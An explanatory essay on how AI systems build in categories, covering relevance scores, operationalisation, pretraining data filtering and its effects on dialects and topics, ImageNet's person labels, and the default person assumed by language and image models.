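# How AI Systems Encode What Is Relevant, What Is Important and Who Counts as a Person

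## What does it mean for a category to be built into an AI system?

A category in an AI system is a class the system uses to sort things, such as "pedestrian" in the software of a car, "high-quality text" in the preparation of training data, or "important memory" in a program that keeps notes about its user. Some categories exist as a written list of labels. Others exist only as a formula with a cut-off, or as a pattern that a model learned from millions of examples and no engineer wrote down. They all affect what the system does, and most of them reach users with no sign that things could have been sorted differently.

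### The parts of a present-day system

Today's chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A neural network is a large web of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. A training program sets the weights automatically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect an immense quantity of material and remove duplicates and content that they consider harmful. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is poor. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

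After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but is an erratic assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare its answers, then adjust its weights to favour the kind people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, an automatic check often replaces the human rater.

An agent is a program, built around a language model, that stores information, plans and acts over many steps. The software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser and a place to keep notes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. The tasks and the rule are separate choices, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) uses "benchmark" to mean only the dataset.

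Many of these programs compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts used in similar ways have embeddings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, "oak" might have the embedding (4, 3), "birch" (3, 4) and "invoice" (−3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Each embedding here has length 5, because √(4² + 3²) = 5.

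- Oak and birch: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Oak and invoice: (4 × (−3) + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

The score runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions), and programmers often use it to measure relevance. But a score of 0.96 means only that the two words appear in similar contexts. It doesn't show whether a note about birches would help somebody whose oak is dying, because the formula includes nothing about the person or the disease.

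### From an idea to a number

Using cosine similarity for relevance is an example of operationalisation, which means choosing a rule that turns a vague idea into something a computer can calculate. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take their account of this step from the quantitative social sciences. It starts with a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. The researcher chooses observable things that seem to go with the construct and writes down how they relate to it. The resulting number is the measurement, and it depends on every assumption made along the way.

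Even measuring height involves assumptions. Shoes and hair may or may not count, and sitting height may matter more than standing height for a person in a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th reading as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles would not remove the error.

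Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. The simplest method uses income as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In symbols, s = i (status equals income) and î = i (recorded income equals true income). Each equation is an assumption that can fail. The first fails for a wealthy artist who earns little. The second failed in Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began when the person submitted the claim. Under this rule, someone who received monthly wages of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could be recorded as earning £2,000 a month and lose money they needed, even though no official had decided that they were well off.

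Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the literature on unfair algorithms come from gaps like this between a construct and its operationalisation. They apply the argument to teacher scores, predictions of reoffending that rely on arrests, and healthcare programs that rely on costs. These cases make the mechanism convincing, but they are too few to show what share of the harm it explains.

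For generative AI, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit definition between the idea and the tool used to measure it. One of its examples is the amount of text in a system's output that demeans social groups. The idea covers every group and every sort of insult. A definition might restrict it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list the patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The tool could be instructions for human annotators, who count the patterns and add up the counts to get the measurement.

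Once the definition is written down, people can argue with it. A colleague might point out that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. Someone else might ask why adding up the counts gives a comparison with vermin the same weight as a comparison with furniture. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the argument, that machine-learning researchers appear to "jump straight" from the vague idea to the tool. When they do, the definition exists only in code, scoring rules and annotators' instructions, where few of the people it affects will ever look.

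### How categories drop out of sight

People built categories into working systems long before machine learning. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied the classifications that offices and hospitals use. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, that people sort things into so they can do some kind of work. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, have no overlapping boxes, and have a place for everything. None of the working systems they examined met those conditions.

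Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that governments use to record what people die of. The original version had some 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use. Anyone who came across that figure later might take it for a finding about illness.

Bowker and Star call this kind of arrangement infrastructure, and they think people stop noticing it because it works: "Really good, usable systems disappear, almost by definition." A clerk filling in a form has no reason to ask who chose its categories. Records of the original arguments go into an archive, if anyone keeps them, while the categories remain in forms and software. Over time, the categories can also shape the evidence that seems to confirm them. If medical records have room only for physical signs, and clinics offer only physical treatments, the evidence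 they produce will fit a purely physical theory of disease.

Bowker and Star drew all this from archives, interviews and published accounts, on subjects ranging from nursing to race classification under apartheid, and they wrote before language models existed. Their account applies well to lists of labels and scoring formulas, which people still draw up in meetings and then forget. It applies less well to what a model learns in pretraining, since no committee decides on those categories or leaves minutes for researchers to study.

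### What a system prefers and what it can represent

Some cultures regard spirit possession as a cause of death. The international list of causes of death has no entry for it, so a fairer ranking of the listed diseases would not help a family who believes a relative died this way. Bowker and Star found that the World Health Organization's rules allowed these deaths to be recorded as "non-existent disease".

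Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, make the same distinction for generative AI, between values and ontology. A system's values concern what it prefers, emphasises or neglects among the things it deals with, while its ontology is the set of things and relations it can represent at all. In their example of a therapy chatbot, examining its values means asking which patients it ignores or treats badly. Examining its ontology may mean asking whether it can represent healing as something a community does together, or only as an individual getting better. They think most research on AI bias has dealt with values.

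They open with pictures from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When Haghighi asked for a picture of a tree, the model returned a solitary trunk with spreading branches. She had imagined a tree with roots. When she began her next request with "I'm from Iran", the model returned a tree with stereotypical Iranian patterns in a desert, again without roots, according to *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an account from Stanford HAI, which Landay co-directs. A request in Persian did not produce roots either. They appeared only when she wrote "everything in the world is connected" before asking for the tree.

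Mentioning Iran changed the scenery and ornament, but not the assumption that a tree stops at the ground. Roots appeared only after a remark about how things in the world are connected. This example illustrates the distinction well, but it is not a measurement, because Haghighi and colleagues print one picture for each prompt and report no number of trials, and image generators give different pictures for the same words. The model may also have left out the roots simply because they grow underground and most paintings and photographs of trees don't show them.

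The last picture also counts against the strongest reading of the example, since GPT-4o evidently could draw roots. The set shows a default, meaning what a system produces when the user specifies nothing. A proper test would need hundreds of pictures per prompt from several models, and judges who marked the visible roots without knowing which prompt produced each picture. Haghighi and colleagues do not claim to have run one. They present even their two longer exercises, in which they questioned four chatbots and analyzed an agent program, as "a kind of thought experiment". Still, for a user who never thinks to mention connection, a persistent default has much the same effect as a real gap in the ontology.

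### Where the choices enter, and why somebody has to make them

Categories enter a system at four places: the data, the design of the model (including its post-training), the programs built around the model, and the scoring. Haghighi and colleagues treat the first three as stages of development and discuss evaluation separately.

Facts about trees could be left out at any of the four. If the people who choose the training pictures include few that show roots, the model will seldom draw any. If the people who design the post-training make raters choose between two rootless trees, the raters can't ask for one with roots. Haghighi and colleagues make this point about human ratings in general, which typically offer limited options. Suppose that a firm then builds a garden-planning agent on top of the model, with a database that holds each tree's species, height and position. The agent has nowhere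 to record that two trees share a network of fungi, even if the model's training data covered the subject at length. If the firm scores the agent by how many of its own trees are alive after a year, the score won't reflect harm to the neighbour's trees.

Better data would help at the first of these places but might do little at the others. Haghighi and colleagues conclude from their exercises that training data can contain different ways of seeing the world that don't appear in the answers unless a user asks for them. The example of the tree with roots is consistent with their conclusion.

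Better engineering could not remove the need for categories, because any system that sorts things has to favour some resemblances over others. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed this in 1969 with a counting argument. Two swans and a duckling can be grouped in eight ways, including the empty grouping. If every grouping counts as a class, the two swans occur together in exactly two classes, the pair and the full trio. Each swan also occurs with the duckling in exactly two. Unless some classes matter more than others, the swans are therefore no more like each other than either is like the duckling. A system that learns from examples also has to favour some resemblances, because the examples alone do not settle how to treat the next case.

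A system cannot avoid choosing between categories by including them all. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death that listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations on a single certificate. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors filling in death certificates already fall back on a few favourite categories. Bowker and Star accept that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and they call the choice of categories "not bad, but dangerous".

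Systems differ in which categories they use, who chose them, and how easily anyone can change them. The answers can also differ greatly within one product. The firm with the garden-planning agent could add a database field for shared roots in an afternoon. If the underlying model leaves roots out because of its pretraining, the firm can try a longer prompt, but that may not work. Changing the model itself is up to its developer, who may need new data and another training run of weeks or months.

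## How do training datasets decide which text is worth learning from?

Developers discard most of the text they collect for a language model. In 2020, OpenAI cut the web portion of GPT-3's training data from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It did this with a chain of programs. Some applied rules that people had written, and others were classifiers, which learn from examples to sort items into classes, usually by giving each item a score.

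### From web crawl to training set

Developers often treat their filtering recipes as trade secrets, so the best evidence comes from public datasets. One of the most fully documented is FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007, and went through these steps:

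1. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites.
2. A language classifier scored each page for English, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.65.
3. Simple rules removed pages with, for example, too much repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. Deduplication removed near-copies. A program compared runs of five words, looked for pages at least 75% alike, and kept one page from each group at random. This left 20 trillion tokens.
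5. More rules removed pages with other suspect features, such as very few lines ending in punctuation. The result was FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens.
6. For a smaller dataset called FineWeb-Edu, a quality classifier then cut the 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Even filtering steps that seem routine involve decisions about which text is valuable. The *RefinedWeb* dataset used a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that commonly used blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites.

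Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicate text across all 96 snapshots together, starting with the newest. In a snapshot from 2013, this deleted 90% of the text. To their surprise, the remaining 10% was worse than what they had deleted, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. One likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear again in later snapshots. They then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately instead.

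They trained small models on text filtered by each of 16 candidate rules, then kept the three rules that most improved the models' average benchmark score. One of these, the punctuation rule, removes any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Nobody had to judge what such a page was worth to a reader, because the test was whether models scored better without pages like it. A rule of this kind will also remove many poems and song lyrics.

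### Thresholds and mixture weights

A quality classifier only scores pages, so the developer must choose a threshold for keeping them. In the invented example below, a classifier scores pages from 0 to 5, and a crawl contains 1,000 pages from each of four sources.

| Source | Pages kept at threshold 2 | Pages kept at threshold 3 | Pages kept at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School lessons | 900 | 700 | 300 |
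| News | 500 | 150 | 20 |
| Hobby forums | 200 | 30 | 2 |
| Song lyrics | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Lessons as a share of all kept pages | 55% | 79% | 93% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 22% of the surviving lesson pages and 85% of the surviving forum pages, although neither the pages nor the classifier has changed. A real example is Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu dataset, which the company released in a stricter version with 1.3 trillion tokens and a looser one with 5.4 trillion.

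Finally, the developer sets the mixture weights, which are the share of training that each source receives and are unrelated to the weights inside the network. According to Dodge and colleagues, GPT-3's mixture was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% a collection called WebText2, 8% each from two collections of books and 3% English Wikipedia. Giving a source more weight can partly offset the effect of a threshold, but it cannot restore the variety lost with the removed pages. In the example above, a developer who applied threshold 3 and then wanted forums to fill a quarter of an 882-page training run would have to show the model each of the 30 remaining forum pages about seven times.

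### What the early filters removed

One crude filter is a list of forbidden words. C4, a dataset drawn from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, excludes every page that contained any word on such a list. The list originally kept obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this filter and found that the filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

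"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" found that, among the identity terms it checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed by the word-list filter used to build the C4 dataset. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were judged non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but a large minority were harmless.

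Their best-known result is that the list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. These rates are less reliable than they look because the classifier was trained on tweets rather than web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to read C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages with the lowest qualifying scores and in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the 42% may therefore have been keyword spam.

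More recent filters make similar mistakes, both passing text they should catch and flagging text that may be worth keeping. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited pretraining filters. The filters passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets, and one flagged a sentence of practical advice that an annotator wanted to keep for people with the relevant health condition.

A classifier that uses a page's whole vocabulary has effects that are harder to foresee. GPT-3's developers trained one to distinguish three reference collections (Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to) from random Common Crawl pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt it from the published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match with census data using the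 schools' addresses.

The main analysis was a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Each school's score was the average probability, from 0 to 100%, that the classifier gave to its text being "high quality". A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points below one in an entirely urban county. Scores were 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. These effects are statistically clear but modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covered only schools that used one particular website template.

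Topic made a much larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't, and doubling an article's length added 9 points.

The scores did not match other measures of quality well. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did, and answers to a question about advertising scored far above the rest. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction. The researchers argue that every choice of reference text carries a "language ideology", a set of beliefs about whose language is correct, and that no corpus is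 truly general-purpose. That argument is an interpretation, but the study did measure the mismatch between the scores and factual reliability, which is a problem for anyone who takes the word "quality" literally.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the web than school newspapers, using the "about me" and "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites. The researchers extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Discarding the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style classifier scored lowest removed 33% of the home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth kept 38% of the news correspondents' pages.

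The highest-scoring groups changed with the reference text. A classifier built on pages linked from Reddit scored game developers highest, while one built on Wikipedia scored prize laureates and sopranos highest. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score higher than individuals, since organisations can pay editors, but individuals scored higher. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

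One widely used language classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages connected with Eastern Asia as English pages connected with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others contained names of products and places that the software failed to recognise as English. Topic usually affected the quality classifiers' results more than place did, and to a large extent these classifiers were filtering by topic.

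### Ratings of educational value

Many developers now have a language model rate text instead of measuring how closely the text resembles a reference collection. Asking a model to rate "quality" in general works badly. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that such broad instructions led to inconsistent labels in preliminary tests, and its team chose narrower targets, including educational value.

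Later datasets have followed the method used to build FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. To save money, they then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having a language model label every page of FineWeb-Edu, itself only a fraction of FineWeb, would cost about $46 million.

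Penedo and colleagues instructed Llama 3 to judge whether a page has high educational value and would help with "teaching from primary school to grade school levels". They chose school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic. The third point requires coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, and the fourth is for pages like a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions. To get all five, a page must be "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". None of the five criteria covers whether the content is true.

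Other papers have adopted this definition. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which argues for repeating a small, strictly filtered set of German text, uses the FineWeb-Edu instructions and the threshold of 3 for one of its datasets. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses a classifier of this type to select the top 10% of pages in English and 20 other languages. Models trained on this selection did significantly better than models trained without a quality classifier, even when the classifier had learned only from English examples.

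Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier increased the share of text about education, history and politics and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. Style also affects which pages are accepted. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. With three different classifiers, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 3.

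Part of that rise may be deserved, since a clearer page can be better to learn from and clear writing earns points under the rating instructions. But Llama 3's ratings also seem too high. Students who scored 100 pages by the same criteria gave on average 0.77 points less. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages on which rewriting made the most difference, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

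Everyday speech fares worst. Deas and colleagues' dialect classifier labelled 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the lowest share of any dataset they examined. The classifier's errors make both percentages unreliable, but those errors would have to differ greatly between the two datasets to explain a thirtyfold drop. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which suggests that using formal writing as the standard doesn't always count against the dialect.

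Loosening the filters would not by itself produce a fair picture of how people speak. The readers found features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but they judged 51% of those texts unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect.

### What filtering gains, and on which tests

Developers can answer these criticisms with strong evidence that filtering works. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, against 33% for models trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion with the next-best public dataset. Savings on this scale matter because compute, the calculation that training requires, is the main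 cost of a large model.

The gains are uneven, however. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports percentage scores on nine benchmarks for models trained with and without FineWeb-Edu's filtering.

| Benchmark | Subject | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 62.2 | 71.9 | +9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 34.0 | 42.3 | +8.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.0 | 48.2 | +4.2 |
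| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 30.3 | 34.3 | +4.0 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 56.1 | 57.7 | +1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 71.3 | 69.9 | −1.4 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 57.5 | 56.0 | −1.5 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 49.9 | 47.9 | −2.0 |

The average rises by 2.6 points, and the whole gain comes from the four tests of school and exam knowledge. Scores on the other five fall slightly overall, although changes of a point or two may be noise. A classifier that looks for material suited to schoolchildren helps most on questions written for them. When the team also adjusted the mix of topics and formats to suit MMLU and HellaSwag, the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5. What the benchmarks test plainly affects which data counts as good here.

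*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that "every data selection method inherently has a target." Its team ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained more than 500 models. Their selection made training 4.7 times as efficient as unfiltered data, and 2.1 times as efficient as DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset already filtered with a quality classifier. These figures imply that DCLM's own filtering made training about 2.2 times as efficient. When the team chose pages to match one varied set of benchmarks and tested on a different set, the models still equalled or beat the alternatives.

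Other developers choose the classifier's examples by the result they want. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports that the model's developers used, as examples of good text, text that had raised a model's performance in trial runs. "High-quality" then means "improves the scores", so the claim that high-quality data improves scores becomes true by definition.

Whether such classifiers find quality in any further sense is the subject of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), who studied the older design with a reference collection. An ideal classifier of this kind gives page x the score

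s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference collection and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 10% of both. They score 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If worked exam answers make up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.01 / 0.011 = 0.91. The exam answers rank first even though the collection holds ten times as many articles. A high score goes to text that is rare on the web, not to text that is typical of the collection.

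In experiments with small models, benchmark accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most reference collections, the models at first got better at predicting text from the collection itself, then got worse. For two of the collections, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the collection's text less well than models trained on unfiltered web text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of quality that doesn't depend on benchmarks. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should learn faster, and may end up better even at predicting the dirty one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked datasets by classifier scores. They conclude that the filters help by removing bad text and by making the remaining text more like the benchmarks. They didn't test ratings of educational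 value, so their conclusion plausibly extends to FineWeb-Edu, but they haven't shown that it does.

Developers themselves have noticed drawbacks to strict filtering. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, object that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard 90% of their data, which leaves too little for very long training runs such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that models trained on quality-filtered web text remained weaker at computer code, and that adding a varied selection of code partly fixed this.

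Developers notice these losses because they need long training runs and test for code. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks guiding data selection are unlikely to contain African American Language. The FineWeb team did measure how well models predict such text, using perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for the model trained on FineWeb and 575 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On tweets in White-aligned English, it was 99 and 192. The FineWeb-Edu model did much better at school science but was much worse at predicting how people write to each other, especially in African American English, which the FineWeb model already predicted less well.

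## Who counts as a person in the data and in the model?

Filters affect people indirectly, by keeping or discarding what they write. Some datasets and models also sort people directly. A dataset can label people's photographs, and a model can learn to treat one kind of person as the default without any engineer deciding that it should. When researchers make a model choose which of two groups to save, its answers can imply that one life in Japan is worth several in the United States.

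### Labels for people in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare programs that recognise objects. Its classes come from WordNet, a database of English developed at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and links the sets by the relation "is a", as in "a coffee table is a table".

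*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes two more steps that turned a noun into a class of pictures. ImageNet's creators looked up each noun in several image search engines, but only about 10% of the results were right. They then paid online workers to click on every picture that showed the concept.

Taking ImageNet's classes from the nouns in WordNet works well enough for apples, but English also has nouns for people's jobs, religions, nationalities, habits and failings. ImageNet ended up with 2,832 classes of people. WordNet's entry for "loser" records only that English speakers use the word, but once it became a class in ImageNet, someone had to find photographs of people to label with it.

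These classes drew little public attention until 2019, when the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen wrote about them in *Excavating AI*. In their examples, a child in sunglasses is labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane is labelled "snob". Other classes were "Bad Person", "Spinster" and "Nonperson". The hierarchy itself divided adult bodies into male and female, and put "Hermaphrodite" under "Bisexual", which came under "Sensualist".

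Crawford and Paglen also built a website called ImageNet Roulette, using a model they had trained only on ImageNet's classes of people. The site found the face in a visitor's photograph and displayed the label the model gave it. Some visitors got "woman" or "person", according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019). Others got labels as specific as "microeconomist", and many got racist ones.

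The site showed what a model could learn from these labels, but not that products in use had learned it. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 classes, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The labels are documented, but Crawford and Paglen's broader claim that politics enters every layer of a training set is an interpretation.

ImageNet's own team, including its co-creator Fei-Fei Li, was by then reviewing the classes. In 2009 the creators had removed any class whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this caught only the words that lexicographers had marked. Yang and colleagues now asked 12 graduate students to flag every class that was offensive in itself or "sensitive", meaning it could offend if misapplied. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining class,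 from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team counted a class as picturable if its average rating was at least 4.

| Result of the review | Classes | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 (56%) | 600,040 | Orphan, separatist, Zen Buddhist |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 (38%) | 443,547 | Epidemiologist, vegetarian, job candidate |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 (6%) | 133,697 | Gymnast, trumpeter, cashier |

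Yang and colleagues planned to delete the unsafe classes, which held about half of the images of people. They also advised against training models on classes that were hard to picture. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed, Crawford and Paglen applauded the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper problems.

The 1,081 harmless classes that people couldn't picture are also a problem, because they can produce stereotypes that no one intended. A photograph rarely shows whether somebody is a vegetarian, yet ImageNet had pictures for that class. Yang and colleagues use the example of "Bahamian" to explain how this could happen. Nobody can reliably recognise a Bahamian by sight, but a search engine will return the most distinctive pictures it has, such as people in traditional costume. Workers who must say whether a picture shows the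 concept tend to answer yes, so the stereotyped pictures end up in the dataset.

A model can learn such a class very well. Yang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 143 of the safe classes. It was right 63.8% of the time on classes that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. But it reached 89% on "Ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many pictures in that class showed ancient objects with no person in them, so the high accuracy shows only that the pictures look alike.

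The review had weaknesses too. Twelve students from one university department decided what was unsafe, and the ratings measured how easily a word brings an image to mind, not how well a photograph can show it. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, though the word applies to every woman and doesn't describe how she looks. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 against 3.36 for "peasant", probably because few of the workers knew it. The classes that were kept still had a narrow range of images; for example, most pictures of a "mother" showed a woman holding a child.

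Yang and colleagues needed more categories to find out whether the remaining photographs showed a fair range of people. Workers labeled each person's apparent gender as male, female or unsure, their skin as light, medium or dark, and their age as one of four groups. The team thought it wrong to publish these labels for individual pictures, so they instead planned a web tool that would let users request a different mix of people in a class.

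### The person a model assumes

Researchers have to infer what a language model encodes about people from its behaviour or its training text, because it has no list of categories of people to inspect. *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) takes the second approach. It uses word embeddings from more than 630 billion words of English web text to compare general words for people, such as "person", with words for men and words for women. The general words were closer to the words for men than to the words for women.

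As with "oak" and "birch", "person" and "man" are close only because they appear in similar contexts. If the web has more reports about male politicians and athletes than female ones, "person" will end up closer to "man" even if no writer thinks of women as less than people. The study is good evidence about the data models learn from, but it doesn't establish how that data affects a chatbot after post-training.

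Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, 136 prompts for pictures of people and generated 50 pictures for each. When a prompt specified neither gender nor nationality, the pictures were most similar to those of men and least similar to those of nonbinary people. They were also more similar to pictures of people from Europe and North America than to pictures of people from Africa and Asia. The similarity scores came from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, so they may reflect some of the bias they were used to measure. Ghosh and Caliskan also checked the results by eye, partly for this reason. Image generators have changed a great deal since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

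A related question is whose people a model favours when a user gives no guidance. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking five newer language models to compare 15 countries two at a time. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "more beautiful people" or "cooler people". An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini, with 20.3 million comparisons, found that it consistently favoured the richer countries of the Global North. On the questions of taste, three of the five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 and a version of Qwen3) leaned towards the Global South.

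The results depended on the task as well as the model. Trhlik and colleagues asked the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. On matters of taste, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by an average of 1.9 places between tasks. All five models favored northern countries more than their own average when asked the question on its own, and less when writing the video script. An audit that used only the standalone question, which auditors usually treat as neutral, would have overstated the northern lean, because this format's results were closer to one end of the range.

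Haghighi and colleagues, who made the pictures of trees without roots, also asked four chatbots, "What is a human?" They developed this and 13 other questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, then put each question once to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. Some of the others were about the meaning of "ontology", the chatbots' own ontologies, and which worldviews would reject the chatbot's definition of a human.

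Bard and GPT-4 each offered several definitions of a human, from biology, culture and other fields. Haghighi and colleagues argue that these all described the same thing, because even the philosophical definition started from the human as a biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after an explicit instruction to consider non-Western ontologies. All four chatbots gave alternatives to their original answers only when asked. When answering the other questions, none of them used a different idea of a human, such as a partnership between a body and the microbes that live in it. Haghighi and colleagues see the same biological individual in the design of a program that simulates people.

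The chatbots also listed Western schools of philosophy separately, such as humanism and rationalism, but often grouped non-Western ones under headings like "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies". There were exceptions, such as Bard and GPT-4 both mentioning Asase Yaa, Mother Earth in the cosmology of the Akan people.

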